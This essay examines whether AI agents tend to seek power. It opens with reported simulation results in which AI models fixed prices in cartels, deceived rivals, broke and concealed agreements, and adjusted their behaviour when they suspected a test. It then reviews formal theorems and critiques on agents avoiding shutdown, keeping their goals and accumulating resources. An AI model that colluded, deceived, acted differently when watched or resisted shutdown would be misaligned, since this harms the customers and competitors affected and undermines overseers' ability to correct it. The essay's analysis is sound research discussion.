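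Such lies save money, but they don't give the agent lasting power over anyone. Price-fixing goes further because it lets the members of a cartel control what customers pay. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in early 2026 and raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, then denied having done so months later. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games.

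The cartels were not very stable. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that in a game between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site relaying a TechCrunch report, Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi K3 and said nothing about it for a week, while rivals undercut Kimi K3.

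Two cases come closest to what the fifth step predicts. Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Opus 5 also started selling wholesale, without being told to, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Both agents had the goal of making money and sought power over competitors as a way to make more. This is Bales's second route on a very small scale, since a rival that has to follow an agent's prices can't undercut them. Both used trade instead of force, although a vending machine simulation offers few opportunities for force.

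The evidence is much weaker for the earlier steps. The agents sought money because their instructions told them to, so their behaviour can't show that an agent with some other goal would seek money as a means. Apart from the one-year limit, the instructions were also close to Bales's example of a broad goal, since they set no upper limit and mentioned nothing else that mattered. In at least one version of the Arena, they included a threat to shut down less profitable agents, according to *Andon Labs*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. An agent that fixed prices under those instructions might have been trying to keep running as well as to make money.

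Some models also detected that the scenario was not real. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese account of Andon Labs' findings, reports that Fable 5.2 recalled details of the research paper behind the test and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap. The model placed only small orders, paid about 40 per cent more for the same goods because it bargained weakly, and came twelfth. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to the model's reluctance to take risks.

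An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can make its behaviour look better as well as worse. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 decided not to fix prices because doing so was risky and "probably against the rules". Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, had refused on the grounds that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. Opus 4.8's reason would no longer apply if it thought nobody was checking.

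Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, argues against dismissing the misconduct on the grounds that people also cheat in games and lie in poker. He says nobody has established that AI models separate a simulation from the real world as reliably as people do. The false invoices in Bottleneck Labs' experiment went to real people, which supports his worry, although different models sent them. Five days before Andon Labs published its results, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Anthropic used different tests, so both findings could be correct.

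A capable agent with a money goal does not always resort to misconduct. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, written in the summer of 2026, observes that Claude models had repeatedly made the highest profits while colluding and deceiving the most. That pattern has not held since. GPT-6 Astra made $15,515, more than Opus 5 or any of the three models that lied in September, and Andon Labs never caught it lying. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, two months after Opus 5 had joined every cartel it could. All these models had nearly the same instructions, so most of the difference probably comes from their training.

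## Theorems about agents that keep their options open

The agents in the business simulations sought money because people told them to. Several researchers have tried to work out mathematically what agents with other goals would do, by finding the best course of action for each of many goals. Most of their theorems concern an agent that can either keep its options open or shut down. One model deals with resources that an agent gathers and spends, which are much more like money than options are.

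### A robot in a hallway

Imagine a robot in the hallway of a house. It can switch itself off permanently or walk into a corridor that leads to a kitchen, a library and a greenhouse. It can't wait in the hallway or the corridor, and each door locks behind it, so it stays forever in the first room it enters.

This is a small *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning, a way of training systems by rewarding them. The robot is always in one of six *states*: the hallway, the corridor, one of the three rooms, or off. Its next state depends only on its current state and action, sometimes with an element of chance. A *reward function* gives each state a number for how good it is for a given goal, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

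The robot also discounts future rewards. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as an immediate one, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward two steps away counts γ² times as much. A reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its value if γ = 0.9 and about 99 per cent if γ = 0.999, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. An optimal policy maximizes total discounted reward.

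Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, used this model to define the power of a state *s*:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

Here V*(*s*, γ) is the total discounted reward that an agent starting in *s* would collect by following an optimal policy for the reward function R. It measures how well the agent could do at one goal. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for the present state, because the agent can't control where it already is. E is the average over many reward functions, so a state has a lot of power if an agent could do well from there at many different goals. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per step. Without it, the figure would usually grow without limit as the agent became more patient.

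Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the robot is off, it collects the same reward at every step, and that reward averages 1/2. From the corridor, it can choose the best of three rooms, and the highest of three rewards averages 3/4. The corridor therefore has a power of 3/4 and being off has a power of 1/2, which fits the intuition that a robot can do more when it is on.

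But once the robot is inside the library, it also has a power of only 1/2, because it can't leave. An optimal agent passes through the corridor and then enters the room it values most, giving up its other options. Money works similarly, since a saver who never buys anything keeps every option open but gets nothing from them.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

The power of a state depends on which reward functions go into the average. If the average included only a function that rewarded being off, being off would be the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues avoid this dependence by taking any set of rewards and considering every way of reassigning those rewards among the states. A claim holds for "most" reward functions, in their sense, if at least as many of these arrangements count for it as against it, whatever the starting rewards.

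"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that states with more options have more power for most reward functions. In the strict version of this result, one state has more options than another if everything an agent could do from the second has an exact counterpart among the things it could do from the first. Few environments have such exact counterparts. For a very patient agent, we only need to compare the long-run outcomes it could reach from each state. For example, a robot in a corridor might be able to end up in any of three rooms.

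Their other main result is that moving towards more options tends to be optimal. In the hallway, switching off is best for the robot if the reward for being off is higher than

(1 − γ) × (the corridor's reward) + γ × (the highest reward among the three rooms).

A very impatient robot compares the reward for being off with the reward for being in the corridor, so it switches itself off for half of all reward functions. A very patient robot gives little weight to its moment in the corridor, and switches itself off only if being off has the highest reward of the four states in which it could stay. If the rewards are independent and identically distributed, each of the four is equally likely to have the highest, so shutdown is best for one reward function in four. Shuffling a fixed set of rewards gives the same fraction, since being off gets the 4 in six of the 24 ways to assign the rewards 1,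 2, 3 and 4 to those states.

The fraction can be far smaller in an environment with more possible outcomes. In the video game Pac-Man, walking into a ghost ends the game at once, which rules out thousands of outcomes that a surviving player could still reach. Turner and colleagues conclude that patient optimal players would avoid the ghost under most reward functions, even though most of these don't resemble the game's actual scoring.

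The same reasoning applies to outcomes other than shutdown. The greenhouse is also best for only one reward function in four, so the robot is just as likely to avoid it. Similarly, an optimal robot that can move freely around a room will tend not to settle in any particular spot. It may still pass through that spot on its way elsewhere, but it can't pass through a permanent shutdown, so an agent that wants to end up anywhere else has to avoid shutdown completely.

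Optimal agents don't always head for the most powerful state available. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues describe, going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going north-east to one with power 2/3. But going north-east is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions, because the northern route is a detour for most goals. Similarly, a woman who wants to teach children to read would usually do better to apply for a teaching job than to make a fortune first.

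Under this definition, an agent also has the power to do anything that some policy could achieve, even if the agent doesn't know that policy. For example, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, so anyone in a ticket shop has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore offer another version, based on the best policy the agent knows. Their theorems still assume optimal agents, a finite number of states, and an agent that can see exactly which state it is in. The researchers caution that trained systems are rarely optimal and that in many real tasks the agent can't see the full state.

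### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the result doesn't require an optimal agent, only one whose choice can be redirected by changing some setting, such as the reward function. If the robot switches itself off under some arrangement of rewards, swapping the reward for being off with the kitchen's, the library's or the greenhouse's produces three new arrangements, and under each of them the robot goes to a room instead. No two of the original arrangements produce the same new one, so the robot stays on in at least three times as many arrangements as it switches off in. The earlier theorem guaranteed only that it would stay on in at least as many.

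This version covers any procedure that chooses according to the expected utility of outcomes, including some kinds of satisficing. For example, suppose the robot picks at random among the lasting states with a reward above 0.5, or among all four if none is that good. If rewards are assigned at random, the robot will still end up switched off only one time in four.

The theorem also covers a robot that ignores rewards and picks one of the four states at random. This robot doesn't want anything, and it usually stays on only because it is on in three of the four states. The theorem is very general partly because it uses such a weak definition of "tending to seek power".

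Turner and Tadepalli also analyse *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player searches a temple for keys, swords and other treasure. One well-known learning algorithm, DQN, never leaves the first room, whatever reward it is given for each treasure. An algorithm that explores better might stay in the first room if a key is worth more than a sword, but would leave to fetch the sword if someone swapped their values.

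They speculate from this that better training methods will produce agents that people can redirect more easily, and that such agents will tend to seek power in the real world. In 2022 they thought it was safe to train an agent on a task only because no agent was competent enough to resist its designers. That reason has weakened as agents have improved. But the theorem would not apply to a robot that switched itself off on request whatever its other settings, and developers can try to build one.

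### Agents that people have trained

Both papers count reward functions that nobody has selected. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) counts only the goals that fit an agent's training. Its example is CoinRun, a game in which an agent was trained to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Getting the coin and getting to the end fitted the agent's behaviour in training equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

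Krakovna and Kramar consider an agent that has to choose between shutdown and other actions in a situation unlike anything in its training. Rewards in the new situation don't affect how well a goal fits the training, so swapping them produces another goal that fits, and the swapping argument still applies. If the agent could reach and keep returning to *n* states in the new situation, and is patient enough, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit its training favour avoiding shutdown. This is three-quarters for three states and 99 per cent for 99.

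The paper lists six assumptions for later work to relax. The agent must learn a goal, drawn at random from those that fit its training. There must be finitely many states and actions, no reward can be negative, and the agent must be patient. The new situation also can't lead back to any state the agent met in training.

Developers could avoid the last of these by including shutdown requests in training and rewarding the agent for complying. Goals that favoured resisting in those situations would then no longer fit the training. It is also doubtful that the agent's goal is chosen at random, even in CoinRun. An enormous number of reward functions fit the agent's training, including many that reward arbitrary positions on the screen, but the agent acted on the simple goal of getting to the end. Tarsney argues more broadly that results which assume a lot about an agent's goals or environment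 give only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of both.

### Resources spread over regions

An earlier model is closer to the example of money. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the universe into regions. At each step, an agent allocates resources to the regions and acts in each one, and some actions need resources that other actions produce. A resource can be anything that makes further actions possible, including energy or a technology. Having more resources never hurts the agent, since it can leave them unused.

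"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" calls a plan a "cheap lunch" if it needs some resources at first but leaves the agent with at least as much as before. For example, solar panels can eventually produce at least as much energy as it took to build them. If an agent doesn't care what happens in a region and a cheap lunch there is compatible with its other plans, at least one of its optimal plans involves gathering resources from that region. If those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without any outside help, every optimal plan involves gathering them.

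Suppose an agent cares only about a forest. Without outside resources, it can bring the forest to a value of 40. Selling stone from a distant quarry would pay for the digging and raise the forest's value to 55, so every optimal plan includes digging up the quarry. If the agent also cared about the quarry, but changes there could lower the quarry's value by at most 10, it would still dig, because 55 − 10 is more than 40. If digging would lower the quarry's value by 20, the agent would leave it alone.

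An agent's concern for a region may not protect the people who live there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy universe of zeros and ones, where the agent can burn a digit for energy and use that energy to change a zero to a one elsewhere. The agent wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about, so it burns nearly everything in the other regions. In the regions it cares about, it turns nearly everything into ones or burns it, so inhabitants who preferred some other pattern would lose it either way.

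The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that powerful systems would leave people alone because resources are so abundant elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent could also use the Earth's resources, such as the roughly ten million joules of sunlight that each square metre of land receives a day. In their model, the agent would leave these resources alone only if taking them used up more resources than they provided. It would also trade with people only as long as it gained more from trade than it would from force.

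This answers Tipler, but the conclusion relies on two disputed assumptions. The first is that the extra resources improve the outcome, which they would not for a system that already had all it needed to book a flight. The second is that the agent knows exactly what each plan will bring. Such an agent can take a resource worth almost nothing to it because it does not face the risk of retaliation that would deter the paperclip maker.

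Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the model mostly establishes a claim about trade-offs, which adds little to familiar discussions. An agent that values the forest more than the quarry will sacrifice the quarry for the forest. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The model does add a precise list of the conditions under which an agent that has nothing against people would still take what people depend on.

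### Power between two agents

Other people hardly appear in these models. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, extended the definition of POWER to two agents and calculated it on small grids. One agent stands for a human and the other for an AI system that dominates the human.

A single agent on a three-by-three grid has more power at the centre than in a corner, because it can reach any square from the centre in at most two moves. In a maze, an impatient agent has about equal power at every junction, but a very patient agent's power is concentrated at a few central squares. Two patient agents may get in each other's way if they find the same few positions useful. In the two-agent experiments, agents with unrelated goals tended to compete over useful positions, although neither objected to the other's goal.

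This is some evidence that conflict can arise without hostility. But it comes from optimal agents with random rewards, so most of the doubts about the original theorems apply here too. Harris agrees that the human-AI version models the limiting case and is a poor guide to the transition, when AI systems might not yet have such an advantage.

Counting options can also be misleading when agents bargain. Suppose a car buyer publicly and irrevocably promises not to pay more than $5,000. She now has fewer options, but if the seller would accept $5,000 rather than lose the sale, she has more power over the price.

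### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

Thorstad accepts the mathematics of Turner and colleagues but denies that it supports Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. An agent that avoids shutdown isn't necessarily trying to disempower anyone. The theorems might explain why people would struggle to stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but have not proved this.

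Wanting to keep its options open might even give an agent a reason not to take over. Thorstad cites Gallow's point that disempowering people could close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Power as the formula defines it is also compatible with any goal. For example, an agent could use a great deal of it to save whales.

The best reply is that people might switch the agent off, so if it would lose something by shutdown, it has a reason to hide from them, copy itself or weaken them. This is how Bales argues from power-to to power-over. The case also doesn't rest on shutdown alone, because the model of regions and resources applies directly to gathering resources.

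The strength of this reply depends on how likely shutdown is. If a robot's owner would almost certainly leave it on, the robot would gain very little by locking the owner out of the house, and even a small risk of failing and being scrapped would make the attempt a mistake. The objection is therefore strong against a forecast of catastrophe, but weaker against the claim that AI systems might seek substantial power, because staying in operation is a form of power.

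### A large, harmless alternative

Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The robot can move between any two of them in a single step but can never leave the network. Suppose Dreamland has six states and the robot can stay in any of them. A patient robot in the hallway could then end up in any of nine states, and the best one is in Dreamland for two-thirds of reward functions. The reasoning used to predict that the robot would avoid shutdown therefore also implies that, for most reward functions, it would confine itself to Dreamland.

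If that prediction is right, developers could remove the danger by giving their systems a Dreamland. If it is wrong, that is probably because an intelligent agent would see little difference between counting one flock of sheep and counting another. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, which weakens the argument that it would avoid shutdown, because that argument relied on the number of states.

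A defender could reply that only differences relevant to the agent's goal should count. If the six dream states always have equal rewards, they count as one, and Dreamland is best for only one reward function in four. This seems right, but the same correction applies outside Dreamland. If the kitchen, the library and the greenhouse always had equal rewards, shutdown would be best for half of all reward functions.

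The defender therefore has to show that futures in which an agent keeps running differ in ways that matter to its goal. This is easy for many goals, since a delivery robot can't make deliveries when it is in Dreamland or switched off. But Omohundro already made this argument about a chess-playing robot, and counting states adds little to it.

### Which goals training produces

The most serious objection is that rearranging an agent's values shows little about what the agent will do, because it acts on the values it has. Thorstad gives the example of meeting an old lady at a crossing, where he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have come to have those values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of arrangements in which he would prefer a crime, but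 it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

The count matters only if slightly different training could easily have given a system that welcomes shutdown one of the shuffled goals instead. Thorstad doubts that this is true of a system that can learn values and has had reasonably good, if imperfect, training. In the 2024 paper, Thorstad complains that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers. They describe what might happen if nobody used any judgement, so they show at most that designers should use some.

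Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but thought it might still be hard to find one that did not encourage harmful power-seeking. Another possible reply is that training itself favours the wrong goals. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a system with large-scale misaligned goals would behave well for as long as it expected its supervisors to penalize bad behaviour. It would then earn high rewards, which would reinforce those goals. If this is right, the problem comes from how training works, and the argument doesn't depend on counting goals. But it assumes that the system already has misaligned goals, and it doesn't show that they are more likely to arise than honest ones, which could earn the same rewards.

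Alexander Turner, who led two of these papers, has since sharply criticized this kind of argument. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a 2024 memo about existential risk, Turner regrets having "misdirected thousands of hours" to proving power-seeking theorems and lists both papers as examples of "irrelevant counting arguments".

One of Turner's reasons is that "reward" means different things in the theorems and in modern training. In the theorems, a reward function describes what an agent is trying to achieve, but in modern training, a reward mainly controls how strongly each example changes the network. The finished system need not pursue reward at all, just as a dog trained with biscuits to fetch sticks may come to like the fetching itself.

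The memo's other main argument, borrowed from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, is that counting leads to false predictions elsewhere. Researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers, using a limited set of sums. A vast number of functions give the right answers for those sums, and almost all of them give wrong answers for nearly every other sum. Someone who counted functions would expect the network to fail on new sums, but trained networks get them right. Training doesn't pick at random among the functions that fit, so there is little reason to assume, as Krakovna and Kramar do, that it picks at random among goals.

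The example removes a reason to expect training to produce bad goals, but it doesn't show that training produces good ones, and Turner says the memo offers no positive argument that alignment is easy. A better counting argument would require measuring how many settings of a network's parameters produce each kind of behaviour, and nobody yet understands networks well enough to do that.

Turner's reassurance also covers only models that learn by predicting text and then receive light training on human feedback. Turner still worries about people turning models into agents and giving them large-scale projects. When a reader asked about systems trained for a very long time on the outcomes of varied tasks, Turner replied, "You train for agency, you might well get agency". Many developers now train their models to complete long tasks as agents, so the systems that Turner set aside in 2024 have become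 the ones that matter most for this argument.

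## Ranking situations by power when the agent's goals are unknown

The theorems of Turner and colleagues apply to agents that collect rewards as they move from state to state. Tarsney looked for a result that would hold for an agent with any goal in any situation, and found one that is true but often gives no prediction. Gallow used similar tools with different assumptions and ended up more sceptical. Both treat an agent's goals as random to represent an observer who knows nothing about them.

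### Choosing between sets of lotteries

Suppose a council must turn a disused field into a wood, a quarry or a housing estate, and an AI system wants to influence the decision. What happens next depends partly on what the system does, such as whether it pays for a survey of rare newts, and partly on chance, such as which councillors are ill on the day of the vote. Tarsney represents a situation like this as a *decision tree*, which branches wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs. Each path through the tree ends in one outcome.

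A *strategy* specifies an action for every choice the agent might face in the tree. Each strategy gives every outcome some probability, and this set of probabilities is a *lottery*. For example, one strategy might give the wood a 40 per cent chance and the quarry and the estate 30 per cent each. A choice between two branches is therefore a choice between two sets of lotteries. An agent that maximizes expected utility takes the branch with the lottery it values most.

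Tarsney represents the observer's ignorance with a *random agent*, whose utilities come from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution favours no outcome in advance, so swapping the utilities of the wood and the quarry gives an equally probable goal. It rules out no pattern of utilities. It also gives zero probability to the agent valuing all the outcomes equally, since the agent would then have no goal. If two branches are equally good, the agent picks one at random.

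A ranking of branches can then be convergent to three degrees:

- *Weakly convergent*: a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher branch as the lower one.
- *Strictly convergent*: a random agent is more likely to choose the higher branch.
- *Absolutely convergent*: a random agent chooses the higher branch with probability 1.

In each case, this must be true for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

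### Four ways of having more power

On this account, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. Each lottery is a point in a triangle with the wood, the quarry and the estate at its corners. The nearer the point is to a corner, the more probable that outcome is. The lotteries available on a branch make up a region of the triangle.

With a small budget, the system might be able to give any one outcome a 40 per cent chance and leave the other two with 30 per cent each. Its region is a small triangle in the middle. With a large budget, it might be able to give any one outcome a 60 per cent chance and leave the other two with 20 per cent each. The new region surrounds the old one, a relation called *interiority*. An agent that values the wood at 1, the quarry at 0.5 and the estate at 0 would get an expected value of 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55 from the small budget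 and 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7 from the large one. Every agent with a goal would gain from the larger budget, by an amount that depends on the goal.

A region can be larger without extending further in every direction. If a donor required the system to spend the extra money on trees, the system could still do everything it could do before, and could also make the wood more likely. This relation between the larger region and the smaller one is called *inclusion*. An agent that cared only about the quarry would gain nothing from the donation, so it would choose at random whether to accept it.

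Both relations depend on which outcomes the agent can influence. But to an observer who doesn't know what the agent wants, being able to secure the wood is as much power as being able to secure the quarry. Tarsney therefore adds a version of each relation in which the observer may relabel the outcomes. In the picture, this means turning or flipping one region before checking whether it fits inside the other.

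| Relation | Branch X gives more power than branch Y if | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | Is more likely to choose X |
| Interiority | Y's whole region lies strictly inside X's | Chooses X with probability 1 |
| Relabelled inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more, once the outcomes have new labels | Is at least as likely to choose X |
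| Relabelled interiority | Y's region lies strictly inside X's once the outcomes have new labels | Is more likely to choose X |

Tarsney proves each entry in the last column. The third is weaker than one might expect. Suppose the first branch leads to a lottery with a 1/2 chance of the wood, 1/3 of the quarry and 1/6 of the estate. The second lets the agent choose between two lotteries, with chances, in the same order, of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If the wood and the quarry swap labels, the first branch's lottery becomes one of the two on the second, so the second gives more power. But compared with the first branch, both of the second's lotteries shift probability from the wood to the quarry. An agent will therefore take the first branch if it prefers the wood and the second if it prefers the quarry, and a random agent is equally likely to have either preference. The additional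 lottery helps only agents that would have taken the second branch anyway.

### Survival, information and money

An agent that no longer exists can't do anything, so only one lottery is left. Tarsney assumes that the agent could have had the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing. Survival then offers that lottery and any others the agent can reach by acting. The assumption is reasonable but not always true. If a company would pay ten guards to watch an idle machine, destroying the machine would free the guards, which the machine could not do by idling.

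Gaining information also increases an agent's power in this sense. A robot that has to cross a river, and doesn't know which of two bridges is closed, will pick the open one half the time. If it looks first, it can always pick the open one. It still has its original lottery available, because it can ignore what it sees and choose with the same odds as before. The statistician I. J. Good proved in the 1960s that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. Information is almost never completely free, but the theorem is still instructive, and Tarsney suggests that results about power may be useful in the same way.

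Money, energy and computing power would satisfy interiority if they made an agent better at pursuing any goal it might have. This case is much more idealized than the case of survival. Money would have to make every outcome easier to secure, including the one in which the villagers decide about the field without outside money. Getting the money would also have to leave every other option open, but a system that spends six months earning it can't spend those months on anything else. Most real choices involve trade-offs like this, so inclusion and interiority will rarely rank an agent's actual options.

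### Two options that no ranking can order

A better definition of power might seem able to fill these gaps by ranking every pair of situations. Tarsney proves that no such definition could predict what a random agent will choose. Suppose the council adds a car park to its list, making four outcomes, and the system can have one of two kinds of influence:

- *Option A*: it strikes one outcome off the list, and the other three are then equally likely.
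- *Option B*: it raises one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves each of the others with 1/6.

An agent that values the car park at 0 and everything else at 1 gets 1 from option A by striking off the car park, but at most 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/6 from option B. An agent that values the wood at 1 and everything else at 0 gets 1/3 from option A and 1/2 from option B. Which option is worth more therefore depends on whether the agent wants to avoid one particular outcome or obtain one.

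A short calculation gives the rule for any agent. If the utilities of the four outcomes, from best to worst, are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, then the expected utility of option B minus that of option A is

((*a* − *b*) − (*c* − *d*)) / 6.

The agent therefore chooses option B if its favourite outcome stands out from the rest more than its least favourite does.

In one distribution that meets all three conditions, almost every agent hates one outcome, and each outcome is equally likely to be the hated one. A random agent will then almost certainly choose option A. If almost every agent instead wants just one outcome, a random agent will almost certainly choose option B. A complete ranking has to put A first, put B first or rank them equally, and each choice fails for at least one of these distributions, so no complete ranking can be even weakly convergent.

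One natural measure of power takes the highest probability an agent could give each possible set of outcomes and averages it over all the sets. Four outcomes form sixteen sets, counting the empty one, and options A and B both score about 0.65. Someone who relied on this measure would expect random agents to choose each option equally often, and could be wrong nearly every time.

To predict the choice, the observer needs to know something about the agent's goals, though not necessarily which outcome it wants. Knowing that the agent is easy to please may be enough.

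### When power is nearly absolute

An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent's goals, no option could be worth more to it than absolute power, so the difficulty with options A and B does not arise. Perfect certainty is probably impossible, but expected utility changes smoothly as the available probabilities change, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

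Agents would still differ in how much they would risk to gain absolute power. Suppose a failed attempt leaves the agent with a utility of 0. The agent that wants only the wood can get 1/2 from option B, so it would accept almost a 50 per cent risk of failure. The agent that hates the car park already gets 1 from option A, so it would accept no risk. Tarsney makes the same two exceptions more generally, saying that near-absolute power will tempt most agents unless their other prospects are already very good or seeking it has very large downsides.

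The prediction is thus strongest for a single system that far surpasses everyone else, and much weaker if future AI systems operate among many competing agents, as people do now. Even the most powerful people are far from having absolute power, and seeking more usually involves serious risks and rules out a quiet life. Most choices there would resemble the choice between options A and B, and an observer would learn little from the fact that power is useful.

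Competition also matters because one agent's power may depend on what others want. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings, but each would give way to anyone who asked for something different. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses by it. If two of them wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one could have absolute power only if the other could not prevent it. Tarsney leaves open how often an agent would gain by disempowering others.

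### Gallow's random desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and represents its desires by giving a number to every complete way the world might go. The numbers are random and independent, so an observer can't infer from how much Sia values one world how much it values another. Each number has the same expected value and is equally likely to fall a given distance above or below it.

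In a single choice between any two acts, such as dancing the Macarena and building a power station, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, and desires that follow a normal distribution, Sia is biased towards acts that *leave less to chance*. If an act could lead to many different worlds, its expected utility is an average over them, and averages tend to fall near the middle. An act with a certain result is more often the best or the worst option.

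The measure of how little an act leaves to chance is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its possible outcomes. It is 1 for a certain outcome and about 0.71 for a coin toss between two worlds. If Sia could choose either of two certain outcomes or a coin toss between two other worlds, it would choose each certain outcome about 35 per cent of the time and the coin toss about 30 per cent. In Gallow's own example, the chances of Sia choosing each of three acts are 38, 33 and 29 per cent. With *n* acts, the chance of Sia choosing any given one would be at least 1/2^(*n*−1), however little it could foresee about that act. This minimum is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four.

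Another bias is towards *keeping more choices*. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize on each of ten days, and taking one ends the game. The first day's prize is the best of the ten under only one in ten possible sets of desires, so Sia waits nine times out of ten. This is true whether an agent fixes a complete plan at the start or predicts what it will want to do later, though in other cases the size of the bias could differ between the two.

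The last bias is towards *preserving desires*. Suppose Sia will have to choose between *x* and *y*, but can first change its desires so that it would certainly choose *x*. If it changes them, it ends up with *x* and new desires. If it keeps them, it can choose whichever of *x* and *y* it now prefers. Even if Sia also cares about what its desires are, keeping them gives it two possible worlds to choose from, *x* or *y* with its current desires, instead of one. If its desires for all three worlds follow the same distribution, the probability that it keeps its current desires is two in three.

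*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), by Southan, Ward and Semler, argues that rational agents don't have to keep their goals. An agent that abandons a goal becomes worse at achieving it, but by then the goal is no longer the agent's, so the agent never acts irrationally. Rationality may indeed not require agents to keep their goals, but the two-in-three result is a forecast about an agent that ranks its futures by its current desires, and such an agent will usually keep those desires anyway. Tarsney's agents never face this choice, because they are certain that their utilities will not change.

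Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources. Sia might leave more to chance by enhancing its own mind, since it can't foresee what a cleverer version of itself would choose. A preference for more choices doesn't always favour survival either. Suppose Sia can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. With at most ten rounds, ten of Sia's eleven possible plans begin with pulling the trigger.

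Even where a bias exists, it may be little help in predicting what Sia will do. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but few will pick either. Getting rid of humanity might also leave a great deal to chance, because the outcome would depend on how people fought back.

### First moves and complete plans

A reader commenting on *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of the paper that Gallow posted online, objected that the equal odds apply to pairs of complete plans, whereas instrumental convergence is about first moves. Suppose a robot assigns random values to 200 parking bays. It can reach 20 of them as it is, or all 200 if it first fits larger wheels. Given any two bays, it is equally likely to prefer either one. But there is a 90 per cent chance that the best bay is one of the 180 it can't reach without the larger wheels,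 in which case fitting them is the best first move.

This is a good objection to using the equal odds as evidence against convergence, though it fits the bias towards keeping more choices. Earlier in the exchange, the same reader imagined an agent that could develop technology and gather resources early on and use them later. Gallow answered that two biases would pull in opposite directions there, because plans that begin by gaining power are more numerous but have less predictable results. Gallow found it "a pretty difficult question" which bias would win. In the parking example, reaching any bay is certain once the wheels are on, so only the number of plans matters. The results of a plan to develop a new technology would be much harder to predict.

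### Where Gallow and Tarsney disagree

Tarsney's and Gallow's results are compatible, and differ mainly in whether two routes can lead to the same outcome. In Tarsney's trees they can, since a wood is the same outcome whether the system spent a fortune on it or nothing. Inclusion requires shared outcomes, because one branch must offer everything that another offers. Gallow argues that in real decisions no two acts lead to the same world, because an agent might care how it got there. For example, a system that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to stop and gather resources, even if doing so would give it more digits in the end.

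In the roulette game, if Sia cares only about whether it ends up alive, and is equally likely to want either result, it will stay safe half the time. It pulls the trigger ten times out of eleven only if surviving one round, surviving two rounds and never having played are separate worlds that it values independently. Another reader of Gallow's draft criticized this assumption of independence, because an agent is likely to value similar worlds similarly. The criticism seems right, for the same reason that six ways of counting sheep in Dreamland should not count as six options. But Tarsney's approach goes too far the other way for some systems. For example, a warehouse agent with a rule against paying suppliers late does care about how it saves money.

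Gallow and Tarsney also differ about which goals are likely. Under Gallow's assumptions, every agent that is easy to please has an equally probable mirror image that is hard to please. If Sia cared only about which of the four ways the field was used, it would then choose options A and B equally often. Tarsney doesn't assume this balance, so Sia could almost always choose A or almost always choose B.

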